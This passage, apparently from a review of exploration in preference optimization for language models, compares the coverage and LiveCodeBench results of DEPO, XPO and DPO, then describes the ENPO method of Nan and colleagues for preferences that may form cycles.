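A more direct measure is the effective number of directions that the collected comparisons cover, as a share of the total. This share was 0.81 for DEPO, 0.77 for SE-POPO's bonus, 0.75 for XPO and 0.73 for DPO. A coverage bonus should raise it, although the figures are reported without spreads. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where test cases supplied the preference labels, DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones. XPO, the best baseline, solved 58.4%, 15.2% and 9.4%. A run with the radius set to zero and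 everything else unchanged would show whether the radius contributes to any of these gains.

### Moving exploration back to the sampler

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) build on XPO's guarantee in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. They credit XPO's bonus with efficient exploration and seek the same for preferences that may form cycles. They first prove that a standard iterative method can get stuck. On one problem, with β = 0.02 and one sample per round, the method has at least a 90% probability of making no useful progress for about 6,700 rounds.

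Nan and colleagues' algorithm, ENPO, reverses the direction of XPO's extra term, raising the likelihood of the learner's own recent responses, which stabilises the updates. A separate policy explores by searching for opponents in poorly covered parts of the problem, and each new comparison pairs one of its responses with one from an earlier policy. ENPO thus has the same two-policy design as the method of Xiong and colleagues, and the same practical difficulty. In their Llama 3 8B experiments, Nan and colleagues replace the search for the exploring policy with a surrogate.
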